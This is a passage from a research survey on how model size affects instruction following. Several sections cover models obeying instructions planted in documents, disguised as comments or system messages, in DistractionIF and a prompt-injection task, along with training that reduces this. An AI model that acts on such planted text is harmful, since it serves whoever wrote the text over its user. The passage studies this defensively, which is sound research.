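In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) test something closer to formatting than labels by asking for things that assistants rarely do. They wrote instructions that require breaking conventions found in common post-training data, such as tidy lists and commented code. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model judges the responses, and its verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

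These are the English scores for two sizes of Qwen3, 30B-A3B and 235B-A22B, each in a non-thinking and a thinking version:

| Type of instruction | Example | 30B | 235B | 30B, thinking | 235B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual formatting | Give ten fitness tips without lists or paragraph breaks | 16.0 | 21.7 | 31.3 | 57.9 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 76.4 | 85.4 | 75.6 | 79.7 |
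| Deliberate flaws | Write three sentences with one, two and three typos | 14.0 | 35.7 | 47.3 | 56.6 |
| Wrong answers | Get only five of ten easy questions right | 14.3 | 21.9 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| Changed instructions | Skip the requests that the prompt later cancels | 39.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 64.8 |
| False passages | Answer from a text that names the wrong author | 45.7 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| Misleading problems | Say how far two runners go on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 38.1 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 40.3 |
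| Faulty questions | Notice that all four options are wrong | 27.0 | 34.8 | 11.1 | 5.9 |
| Overall | | 30.4 | 40.3 | 49.2 | 54.2 |

The larger non-thinking model did better on all eight types. The larger thinking model did better on five and trailed on the other three by about two, six and two questions, which could easily be luck. In Chinese, the larger thinking model trailed on only one type, by less than one question.

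The top row matters most for format compliance. Among the thinking models, the larger one led by 27 points on the English questions. That is only about two and a half standard errors, because there were just 41 English questions of this type, but the larger model also led by 27 points on the Chinese questions. A learned preference for lists didn't hold the larger model back more than the smaller one.

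Thinking raised the overall score at both sizes, even though reasoning training can hurt format compliance. *Inverse IFEval* also reports lower scores when Qwen3 models ran with thinking turned off. But on faulty questions, the thinking versions did far worse than the non-thinking ones. In a typical wrong response, Claude Opus 4 worked out that its answer wasn't among the options, then picked one anyway. The prompt didn't tell it to object, so this type of question tests judgement more than instruction following.

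Some of the judge's decisions are debatable. One prompt asked for descriptions of 23 high-protein foods and banned "bullet point format". OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote a numbered list, which the judge marked as a failure. Most users would probably agree, but the response contained no bullet points.

Most failures on this test seem to be lapses rather than inability. When the team generated 32 responses to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tried scored close to 90% or higher. They blame the lapses on conventions learned in post-training. That is plausible, but they didn't test base models or change any model's training, so the conventions could also come from pretraining.

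### Wrong answers on request

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 with thinking turned off. Each model answered the same questions under a normal instruction and a reversed one. The reversed instruction asked for an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the answer to a maths problem.

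A weak model could appear to follow the reversed instruction just by getting the question wrong. To rule this out, Farajidizaji and Raina counted only questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

failure rate = (questions with the ordinary right answer under both instructions) / (questions with the right answer under the normal instruction)

A lower rate is better. These are the averages over three wordings of each instruction:

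| Failure rate (%) | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: RACE-Middle | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Multiple choice: ARC-Challenge | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Multiple choice: OpenBookQA | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
| Sentiment: short informal texts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Sentiment: Rotten Tomatoes | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
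| Sentiment: financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Maths: MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Maths: ASDiv | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Maths: MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

The 27B model failed much less often than the 0.8B model on all nine datasets. But in 9 of the 36 steps from one size to the next, the larger model failed more often.

Wording explains at least some of these reversals. On financial news, the 9B model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings. With an average of 57%, that means the model failed less than 7% of the time with one wording and more than 80% with another. A study that used only one wording could have found a very low or a very high failure rate for that model.

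The increase on MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic word problems, is the clearest exception at the largest size. The 9B model gave the original answer instead of doubling it on about 7 of the 141 problems it could solve, and the 27B model did so on about 31 of 175. The 27B model's ability to solve more problems doesn't explain the increase, because the share of undoubled answers across all 180 problems also rose, from 4.6% to 17.2%.

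Wording may account for part of the MultiArith result, since the 27B model's rate had a standard deviation of almost nine points. The model's failure rate was below 6% on the other two maths datasets, which also contain simple word problems, so that result doesn't show that the largest model is generally worse at dropping the usual answer.

### Why the Prize's results can still be right

The Prize mostly tested base models, while most of the newer results come from post-trained ones. Researchers have tested this difference directly, and it doesn't explain the improvement. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow swapped labels. Gao and Gao found that post-training raised both pulls in Qwen3-4B by about 2.5 times in log-odds, leaving the balance between them almost unchanged. In the Prize's own results, accuracy on Resisting Correction also fell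 more steeply in models trained with human feedback. More recent post-training may work better on unusual instructions, but these studies don't compare base and post-trained versions across several sizes of a current family.

The studies also scored models differently. Most of the Prize's tasks compared the probabilities of set answers, whereas Li and colleagues and *Inverse IFEval* scored what the models wrote. Farajidizaji and Raina compared scores for the permitted answers on multiple choice and sentiment, and read free text on maths. Larger models generally did better under both methods, but the methods were applied to different tasks, so this isn't a controlled test of whether scoring matters.

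Other evidence suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation. Gao and Gao compared answer probabilities in base models, much as the Prize did, but larger models still followed the prompt better than smaller ones. Models can also fail when they generate text freely. McKenzie and colleagues show GPT-4 correcting a misspelling in a sentence that the prompt told it to repeat.

The kind of task probably matters more. PaLM was tested in both lines of research, with opposite results. On Redefine, its accuracy fell with size, but larger PaLM models were better at following swapped labels. The models had the same pretraining in both cases, so the difference must come from the task, the prompt or the scoring. One difference is that the swapped-label prompts contained 32 examples and Redefine's contained none. When a single example was added to Redefine, the largest PaLM did better than the smallest.

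How far an instruction departs from habit may matter too. "Return twice the answer" is an explicit request for something unusual, but "Repeat the input" doesn't mention spelling, so a model could treat "prios" as a typo that the user wants fixed. Small models also score differently on the two kinds of task. The smallest PaLM already did very well on Resisting Correction, so larger models had little room to improve and a stronger habit could easily lower the score. Small Qwen3.5 models failed most of the reversed instructions, which left larger ones plenty of room to improve.

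Older models didn't always drop a learned convention when the prompt explicitly reversed it. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (2022) found that larger models did worse when the prompt negated the usual instruction, because they treated the two versions as the same request. It conjectures that negated instructions are too rare in pretraining text to outweigh the familiar version. Larger Qwen3.5 models handle very similar requests well, but the studies don't show which change in training or scale made the difference.

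None of these studies varies how explicit the instruction is while keeping the task and model family the same. A simple test would be to run Resisting Correction on every size of Qwen3.5, first with "Repeat the input" and then with "Repeat the input exactly, including any spelling mistakes". If the larger models failed only with the first wording, they would probably be misinterpreting what the user wants. If they failed with both, a strong prior would be the better explanation.

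The distinction between implicit and explicit prohibitions also applies to code fences. A prompt for "only a JSON object" implicitly rules out a fence, just as "Repeat the input" implicitly rules out a correction. GPT-4o, for example, mostly stopped adding fences once the prompt explicitly prohibited them.

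## Why would a larger model obey formatting notes that were not meant for it?

Larger models probably obey these notes because they are better at spotting instructions and carrying them out, but not always better at working out which ones come from the user. In one test of leftover formatting notes, the largest Qwen3 model did far worse than the smallest. In some other families the larger model does better, so this isn't a general effect of size. Extra training can also greatly reduce the problem without changing the model's size.

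Suppose a user asks for a French translation of this text, copied from an old web page:

> The shop is closed on Monday. (output as JSON) Deliveries start again on Tuesday.

The words in brackets are left over from some earlier use of the text. Four possible outputs are:

| Output | Did the task? | Obeyed the note? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole text in French, including the note | yes | no |
| The two sentences in French, without the note | arguably | no |
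| A JSON object containing the French sentences | yes, in the wrong format | yes |
| The original English text | no | no |

The last output avoids the distraction only because the model did nothing, so ignoring a note does not by itself show that a model understood the request.

To return JSON here, a model has to recognise the note as an instruction, apply it to its own output, and be able to write JSON. If a small model takes these three steps 50%, 60% and 50% of the time, it would obey the note 15% of the time. A larger model with rates of 95%, 50% and 99% would obey it 47% of the time, even though it is slightly less likely to make the mistake of applying the note to its own output.

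### Leftover notes in DistractionIF

Su and colleagues built their test, DistractionIF, from documents of this kind. Each case pairs one user request with a text containing three distractor instructions. The requests cover 13 tasks, such as translating, polishing or extracting names. The distractors come from a list of about 40 kinds, including demands for JSON, numbered lists, a word limit or a particular tone.

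Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the texts, disguising the notes as comments, reminders and system messages. It also wrote a correct answer and five yes-or-no scoring questions for each case. The team checked all the questions by hand and corrected about 2% of them.

GPT-4o judges whether each response did the task, ignored each of the three notes, and used the right format. A response passes only if it meets all five criteria. The team checked 200 of GPT-4o's judgements for each of several models and found few errors.

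The test arranges the request and the text in three ways: both in the same message, the text one message before the request, or the request in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions.

With thinking turned off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for Qwen3-0.6B to 37.6% for the 235B model. Even with only 100 cases, that gap would be about four standard errors, too wide for chance to explain. Yet the 235B model scores almost 29 points higher than the 0.6B model on IFEval, also with thinking off. So the larger model follows the user's formatting instructions more often, but it also more often follows instructions that didn't come from the user.

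Much of the fall seems to happen among the larger models. Qwen3-8B's three scores, from a later experiment in the same paper, average 59.1%, which is only seven points below the 0.6B model but 21 points above the 235B model. The 235B model also has a mixture-of-experts design, so its size is not the only difference.

One of the published examples shows a weakness in the scoring. The user asks for the names, places, times and events in an email about a server failure. In a comment thread below the report, a manager asks for an ordered list for a weekly summary. A numbered list is scored as a failure, but a model might well use one for this task even without the manager's comment. Scoring the same documents with the notes removed would show how often that happens. Without this comparison, a larger model that tends to use lists would look more distractible than it is.

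Thinking lowered the scores of the dense Qwen3 models, which go up to 32B, but raised those of all three mixture-of-experts models (30B-A3B, 80B-A3B and 235B-A22B). Su and colleagues suggest that thinking helps once a model is large enough and has this design. But 30B-A3B is no larger than the dense 32B model and uses about a tenth as many parameters per token, so size can't explain why thinking helped the first and hurt the second. The difference might come from their design or their post-training.

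### Notes that small models can't carry out

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the smallest model often ignored a note in its documents mainly because it couldn't do what the note asked. The note forbade summaries. When asked for a summary, Qwen3-1.7B obeyed the note 26% of the time, the 4B model 74% and the 32B model 95%.

However, they put the document in the system prompt, which normally contains instructions that models should obey. Following a note there is more reasonable than following one in text the user pasted into a message. The rise from 26% to 95% may therefore partly reflect better obedience to system prompts.

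The same study also tested a note requiring a single JSON object, similar to the note in the shop example. Six models from three families obeyed it between 31% and 98% of the time, with no steady trend by size. Qwen3-32B obeyed the note 67% of the time when the user asked for a summary, but only 10% when the user asked it to put information into a structured format. Models may be less likely to follow a stray formatting note when the user's own request already specifies a clear format.

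DistractionIF's main scores combine all the kinds of note, so the drop for larger models could come mostly from notes about tone, length or the task itself. A separate pass rate for each kind would show whether larger models are worse at ignoring formatting notes.

The Inverse Scaling Prize included a similar task, Prompt Injection. The model is told to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them. It then sees several solved examples, followed by a sentence that is itself a command, which it should treat like the others. The score depends on the probability the model gives to the correct continuation.

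McKenzie and colleagues found that performance followed an inverted U. It was poor in the smallest models, improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, and then got worse in every series. Their explanation is that the smallest models couldn't copy or capitalise reliably, medium-sized ones learned to follow the examples, and larger ones began to follow the command instead. DistractionIF may show only the falling side of such a curve, since even Qwen3-0.6B can do most of the tasks.

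DistractionIF counts failed responses, but the Prize's score can keep falling after a model has started to fail, as the model gives the right continuation less probability. The Prize result therefore doesn't show how many more commands the larger models would have obeyed.

### Families in which the larger model did better

Most model families don't show the same decline, so size itself probably doesn't make models more distractible. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite, proofread, translate or restyle 2,000 texts that were themselves questions or requests. For example, a model had to translate a maths problem without solving it.

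Llama 3.1 70B succeeded on about 44% of the texts and the 8B model on 16%. The 70B model did better on 17 of the 20 combinations of task and text, and both scored zero on the other three. Of OpenAI's two models, the smaller did better. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 56% of the texts and GPT-4o on 47%, with GPT-4o lower on 16 of the 20 combinations. The gap in their overall success rates is more than five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In one failure, GPT-4o was asked to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function, but wrote the function instead.

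The kind and length of text also matter. Five of the six models did worst on long passages that ended in a question, which they tended to answer. The exception, GPT-3.5, did worst on questions that test for social bias. When Hwang and colleagues varied the length of these passages in translation tasks, Llama 70B's success rate fell from 28% at an average of 362 tokens to 5% at about 3,000. The larger models' advantages in other tasks helped little here.

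In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) asked older models to translate ordinary questions. Larger models mostly did better. The models' output was a question, as it should have been, 90% to 93% of the time when they translated into English but only 71% to 75% of the time when they translated from English.

Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a question is more distracting in a language the model knows well, and these models had trained mostly on English. The averages for the two translation directions come from partly different sets of models, which could affect the comparison. But the gap is just as wide for Russian, where the same models translated in both directions. This suggests familiarity with a kind of text can make a model more likely to act on it, even when increasing the model's size doesn't.

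*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a related skill, choosing between instructions of different rank. It ranks system prompts highest, followed by the user's messages, earlier conversation, and the output of tools such as web search. Its 3,538 examples cover nine tasks, and a program scores how well the model carries out the higher-ranking instruction.

The table gives scores on two tasks with conflicting instructions, with the smaller or lower-tier model first. In the formatting task, the system prompt sets a format and the user asks for an incompatible one. In the verb task, the system prompt asks for the verbs in a text, but the user's message begins with a request to translate the text.

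| Models | Average of all tasks | Formatting, single turn | Listing verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 44.3, 70.0 | 33.9, 49.5 | 47.7, 77.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet | 27.9, 30.7 | 15.4, 10.8 | 7.3, 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 18.1, 24.2 | 22.7, 15.0 | 20.0, 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 11.3, 14.0 | 14.5, 14.3 | 21.8, 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Large | 15.0, 29.4 | 22.6, 25.2 | 15.8, 11.0 |
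| Qwen2 7B, 72B | 16.4, 47.8 | 14.5, 35.8 | 14.1, 53.7 |

The larger model has the higher average in all six pairs, but does worse at listing verbs in four of them. Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.3 on that task when there was no conflicting request, so it could list verbs. When the text began with another instruction, it did something else and scored zero.

Haiku beat Sonnet on five of the nine tasks, including both formatting tasks. Sonnet's higher average depends on a single task, finding the shortest username in a tool's output, where it scored 39.0 with a conflict and Haiku scored 1.5. Without that task, Haiku would average 31.2 and Sonnet 29.7. But Haiku scored only 33.0 on the username task even without a conflict, so its low score there isn't all due to distraction.

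IHEval is only indirect evidence about leftover notes. A user who asks for a different format wants that format, even if the developer's instruction should take priority, whereas "output as JSON" on a web page may not be meant for the model. Still, the wide differences between families make it hard to attribute Qwen3's decline to size alone.

### How surprising each model finds the wrong answer

Su and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. They argue that larger models see less difference between a correct answer and a distracted one, and they use perplexity to measure this. They took 131 single-turn cases that Qwen3-235B-A22B had failed. For each case, they measured how surprising six smaller Qwen3 models found Gemini's correct answer and the 235B model's distracted one. The ratio is

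R = perplexity of the distracted answer / perplexity of the correct answer

A higher ratio means that the model favours the correct answer more strongly. Since the logarithm of perplexity is minus the average log-probability per token,

log R = average log-probability per token of the correct answer − average log-probability per token of the distracted answer

The table applies this to the average perplexities, so the last column is approximate.

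| Qwen3 model | Correct answer | Distracted answer | Ratio | Log-probability gap per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 | 0.81 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 | 0.94 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 | 0.26 |

Both the 0.6B and 32B models strongly favour the correct answer, although Su and colleagues conclude that the distinction has "largely evaporated" at 32B. If both answers are 100 tokens long, the 32B model's gap of 0.26 per token adds up to 26, which makes the correct answer e²⁶, or about 200 billion, times as likely. For the 0.6B model, the factor is about 10³⁵.

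Length complicates this comparison, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so shorter answers tend to be more likely. By the 32B model's figures, a distracted answer of 80 tokens would be about as likely as a correct one of 100. The model could therefore still follow a note that leads to a very short answer, such as "yes".

A model can also fail often while giving one particular correct answer a much higher probability than one particular distracted answer, because there are many ways to obey a note and the chance of obeying it is the sum of their probabilities. The models' own answers had average perplexities of only 1.5 to 1.8, far below those of either answer in the table, so neither Gemini's wording nor the 235B model's was close to what the smaller models would normally write.

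The first few tokens may matter most. If a model has a 70% chance of starting its translation with a curly bracket, it will usually return JSON, but averaging over a hundred tokens can almost hide that tendency.

The choice of answers may also have caused part of the fall in the ratio. The distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, while the correct ones came from Gemini. As Qwen3 models get larger, they may become better at predicting the largest one's style, which would lower the ratio even if they were no more likely to obey a note. A fairer test would use correct and distracted answers from the same model, preferably one outside the Qwen family.

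The cases were also selected from those the 235B model had failed, which is a milder form of the selection problem in Hakim's brevity study. If the models closest to it in size tend to fail on the same documents, this choice will exaggerate the trend. The ratio also rises from 2.24 at 0.6B to 2.55 at 1.7B before it falls. The later decline is steady enough to be worth explaining, but it doesn't show why larger models obey the notes.

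### Training the 8B model to ignore the notes

Su and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using 2,000 single-turn cases generated in the same way as the test. They used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each prompt, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Each answer's reward was the share of the five criteria it met.

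| Test (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DistractionIF, single-turn | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| DistractionIF, multi-turn | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| DistractionIF, system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 82.07 | 82.99 |
| IFBench | 28.60 | 29.27 |

The gain was largest when the request was in the system prompt, an arrangement the training didn't include. The multi-turn gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Scores on IFEval and IFBench hardly changed, so the model didn't learn to ignore stray notes by ignoring formatting instructions in general.

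After training, the 8B model averaged 69.3% on DistractionIF, above the 0.6B model's 66.0%. But its perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, which in log-probability is about a tenth of the way back to the 0.6B model's ratio. If the ratio determined how well models ignore notes, such a small rise shouldn't have been enough for the 8B model to overtake the 0.6B model.

The 8B model had the same number of parameters before and after training, so its size didn't force it to obey the notes. This doesn't explain why it originally obeyed them, because training can correct a fault it didn't cause. It also doesn't show that the same training would work on the 235B model. The training and test documents came from the same process, so some of the gain may come from learning to recognize Gemini's planted notes.

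Explaining the problem in the prompt seems to help less. When Hwang and colleagues added an instruction to treat any question or request in the text as plain text, Llama 70B's success at translating reasoning questions rose only from 70% to 75%, and its success on requests for code didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues added the ranking of instructions to the system prompt and saw no clear improvement. GPT-4o handled conflicting instructions best in their test, probably because OpenAI had trained it to follow such a ranking.

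## Do differences in post-training explain the gap?

Differences in post-training probably explain part of the gap. Alibaba post-trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B in different ways, and post-training can change format compliance by far more than the two models differ. When researchers trained several sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on the same instruction data, the larger model scored higher on IFEval every time, but they trained no model above 14 billion parameters. Training a model to reason also often lowers its compliance, but this could put larger models behind smaller ones only if it lowered compliance more in the larger models, and there is little evidence that it consistently does.

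### Two recipes within Qwen3

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds of post-training. Alibaba put its flagship models, the 32B and the 235B-A22B, through four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on long worked solutions to maths, coding, logic and science problems.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 hard problems with checkable answers.
3. More fine-tuning to add a non-thinking mode, using examples of instruction following, writing and other general tasks.
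4. Reinforcement learning on over 20 kinds of task, with rewards for following instructions about content, format and length.

Alibaba trained the other six models (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 30B-A3B) by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model. Each student was first fine-tuned on its teachers' responses. It then generated its own responses, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to those of the 32B or 235B model. Distillation took about a tenth as much computing time as the four stages.

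A comparison of the 14B and 32B models therefore mixes two effects:

32B score − 14B score = (32B with four stages − 14B with four stages) + (14B with four stages − 14B distilled)

The 32B model scores 6.9 points lower than the 14B model on MathIF, a difference that combines the effects of size and training recipe. If distillation gave the 14B model ten points more than four-stage training would have, the 32B model would be about three points better under equal training. Alibaba reports no score for a 14B model trained in four stages, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from each effect.

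The same problem affects DistractionIF, where the distilled 8B model ignored stray notes far more often than the 235B flagship. It doesn't affect the other MathIF reversal, between the 4B and 8B models, because Alibaba distilled both.

Distillation explains why a smaller model might match a larger one better than why it might win. A perfect student would score the same as its teacher, so the curve should flatten as students approach the teacher's size. The IFEval scores with thinking fit this well, since the 8B, 14B and 32B models are within half a point of each other. The student's seven-point lead on MathIF is harder to explain. Distilled models can still beat models trained directly, as when distillation took an 8B model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 and reinforcement learning took the same starting model to 67.6%. That experiment covered only maths and code, so it doesn't show which method is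 better for formatting.

The later stages had a large effect on the 32B model's compliance. These are its scores in thinking mode:

| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Length control (in-house) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

The 12-point rise on IFEval is more than seven times the largest drop between neighbouring model sizes in Alibaba's results. A modest difference in how much general training two models in the same family receive could easily reverse their ranking.

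DeepSeek's distilled models suggest that size itself matters little between 14B and 32B parameters. DeepSeek trained both versions the same way, and in Alibaba's tests the 14B model scored 72.6% on IFEval and the 32B model scored 72.5%. When size has so little effect, the training recipe or chance can determine which model in a family scores higher.

### A newer 70B model overtakes the 405B one

Llama provides a rough natural experiment. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, in the three sizes that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, then released a new 70B model, Llama 3.3, in December. The scores below are from the *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page in Microsoft's model catalogue. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports the same IFEval scores of 92.1 and 88.6, citing Meta's model card.

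| Model | IFEval | MMLU (general knowledge) | MMLU-Pro (harder questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 73.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.6 | 88.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 86.0 | 68.9 |

Meta's IFEval scores for Llama 3.1 are three to five points higher than Alibaba's scores for the same models, probably because Meta used a more lenient one of IFEval's four metrics.

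Within Llama 3.1, the larger model always does better. But the new 70B model beats the 405B model, which has nearly six times as many parameters. If these are prompt-level scores, its lead is about two standard errors, and its gain over the old 70B model is about two and a half. Its MMLU score didn't change, and the 405B model is still ahead on both knowledge tests, so the update improved instruction following much more than knowledge.

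Llama 3.3 70B has the same architecture as Llama 3.1 70B but a new post-training recipe, according to *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a page from the engineering school VIPS. If Meta also started from the same pretrained model, post-training accounts for the newer model's entire 4.6-point gain.

Something similar happened in Qwen3. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that an updated 4B model scored 83.4% on IFEval, compared with 81.2% for the original 4B and 83.0% for the original 8B. Its lead over the 8B on IFEval is too small to matter, but on Arena-Hard, which compares models' answers to difficult user requests, the updated 4B won 43.4% of the time and the 8B won 15.5%.

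These cases show that the post-training recipe can matter more than size. But they compare a newer small model with an older large one, so they can't explain why a small model would outperform a larger one from the same family released on the same day, unless the developer also used different recipes for those two.

### What reasoning training costs at a fixed size

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RedStar*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 20,000 long solutions to maths and coding problems. The solutions came from QwQ, Alibaba's early reasoning model. Every model in this table has 32 billion parameters:

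| Model | IFEval, prompt-level strict (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.2 |
| RedStar | 55.5 |
| QwQ, November 2024 preview | 41.4 |
| QwQ, 2025 release | 83.9 |

Alibaba reported the last figure. It shows that a 32B model can reason at length and still follow formats, so the preview's low score reflects how Alibaba trained that version.

Some of the loss may come from scoring. If the scoring program counts a model's reasoning as part of its response, a ban on commas is almost impossible to satisfy. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested six models with 14 to 671 billion parameters and found that all of them followed instructions about their reasoning much less often than instructions about their final response. Length may also matter, because models that write twice as much will break more word limits. On a set of long writing tasks, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 1,023 words, while RedStar averaged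 2,374 and the QwQ preview 2,312.

The effect of training can be even larger in a small model. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) started from the Qwen3-1.7B base model and recorded a format score on AIME 2024 after each kind of training. Fine-tuning on reasoning lowered the score from 77.5 to 61.3. A further 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised it to 85.4, but 100 steps of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, lowered it to 5.8. Responses after self-distillation averaged 35,896 tokens, more than twice the length after reinforcement learning, so many may never have reached a final answer.

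### Does the larger model lose more?

Reasoning training can cause the larger model to follow formatting instructions worse than the smaller one only if it reduces the larger model's ability to do so by more. An equal loss in both models would leave their order unchanged.

Fu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on maths, then ran MathIF on them. For fine-tuning, they used 18,000 correct solutions that QwQ-32B had written. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers, and in one version they added a small bonus for marking off the reasoning from the answer. These are the percentages of problems on which the models met every constraint:

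| Training | 1.5B | 7B | Larger model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 5.95 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.86 | 7.86 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 | 7.62 | −0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.52 | 10.48 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning with the bonus | 10.95 | 14.52 | 3.57 |

Fine-tuning halved the 7B model's compliance, a drop of more than three standard errors, and eliminated its lead. The 1.5B model's two-point drop could be due to chance. The 7B model's average maths score rose from 13.6% to 23.1%.

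This looks like it would explain a reversal, but both models may simply have fallen to the score a model would get by ignoring every constraint. That score is above zero because a response can meet a generous word limit by accident. Fu and colleagues also trained two maths-specialised Qwen2.5 models, and 12 of the 16 scores after training were between 7% and 9%. The 1.5B model started close to that level, so its score could fall only slightly.

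Xu and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a test of long writing. As they increased the number of reasoning examples in training from zero to a million, the 7B model's score fell from 83.2 to 37.6, while the 14B model's declined more gradually. They suggest that small models forget more of their other skills when they specialise in reasoning. The test measured general writing quality, but if format compliance behaves the same way, reasoning training would widen the larger model's lead.

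A model can also reason because the prompt tells it to, with no extra training. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared direct answers with answers after step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, every model but one did worse with reasoning. The table uses instruction-level loose scores:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 8.3 |
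| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 7.0 |

The drop doesn't grow steadily with model size. With reasoning, Llama 3 8B fell behind Llama 3.2 3B, but those models come from different releases, and the 70B model's score dropped no more than the 1B model's. The Qwen scores are well below Alibaba's own, even though this scoring method is more lenient. Comparisons within each row are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

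The team read the cases in which reasoning changed the result. Reasoning helped with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting a response in quotation marks, but hurt with simple limits, because models focused on the content and missed a word count or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule. Someone who needs only JSON may therefore gain from reasoning, even if it lowers the model's overall IFEval score.

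Some models recovered much of the loss when asked to check and revise their answers. Llama 70B gained 7.0 points and nearly returned to its direct score, whereas Llama 1B lost a further 5.7. Larger models seem better able to recover the loss this way.

### The distance between the instruction and the answer

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning separates the constraint from the answer, so the model gives the constraint less weight by the time it starts to write. Compliance was lower in responses with longer reasoning in all three models they examined, including Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B. But harder problems also produce longer reasoning, and they could lower compliance for other reasons.

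Their next experiment avoids that problem. Each time a 1.5B model tried to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. On the same GSM8K problems, the share of constraints it met fell steadily as they raised the number of interruptions from two to eight. This is better evidence that longer reasoning itself does harm, although a model that keeps being interrupted may behave differently from one that reasons for longer on its own.

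They also trained this 1.5B model with different caps on response length. It met every constraint on 19.1% of problems with a cap of about 1,000 tokens and on 14.3% with a cap of 8,000, while its maths score rose from 28.7% to 39.8%. The difference in compliance is slightly under two standard errors, and compliance doesn't fall steadily across the caps in between.

Finally, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain is more than twice the amount by which it had originally trailed the 14B model, so the 32B model could follow many of the constraints it had missed. But the team didn't repeat the constraints for the 14B model, which might have gained just as much. Reasoning length would explain the gap only if the 32B model reasons for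 longer or loses more compliance with each extra token.

### Do larger models learn to write too much?

Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, could produce a similar fault without any reasoning. If people tend to choose longer responses, the reward based on their choices will favour length. Suppose it adds one point for every 100 extra words and subtracts two for breaking a word limit. A response 300 words over the limit would then score one point more than a response exactly at the limit. According to the length-bias hypothesis, larger models learn to favour length more strongly because they are better at finding what earns a high reward.

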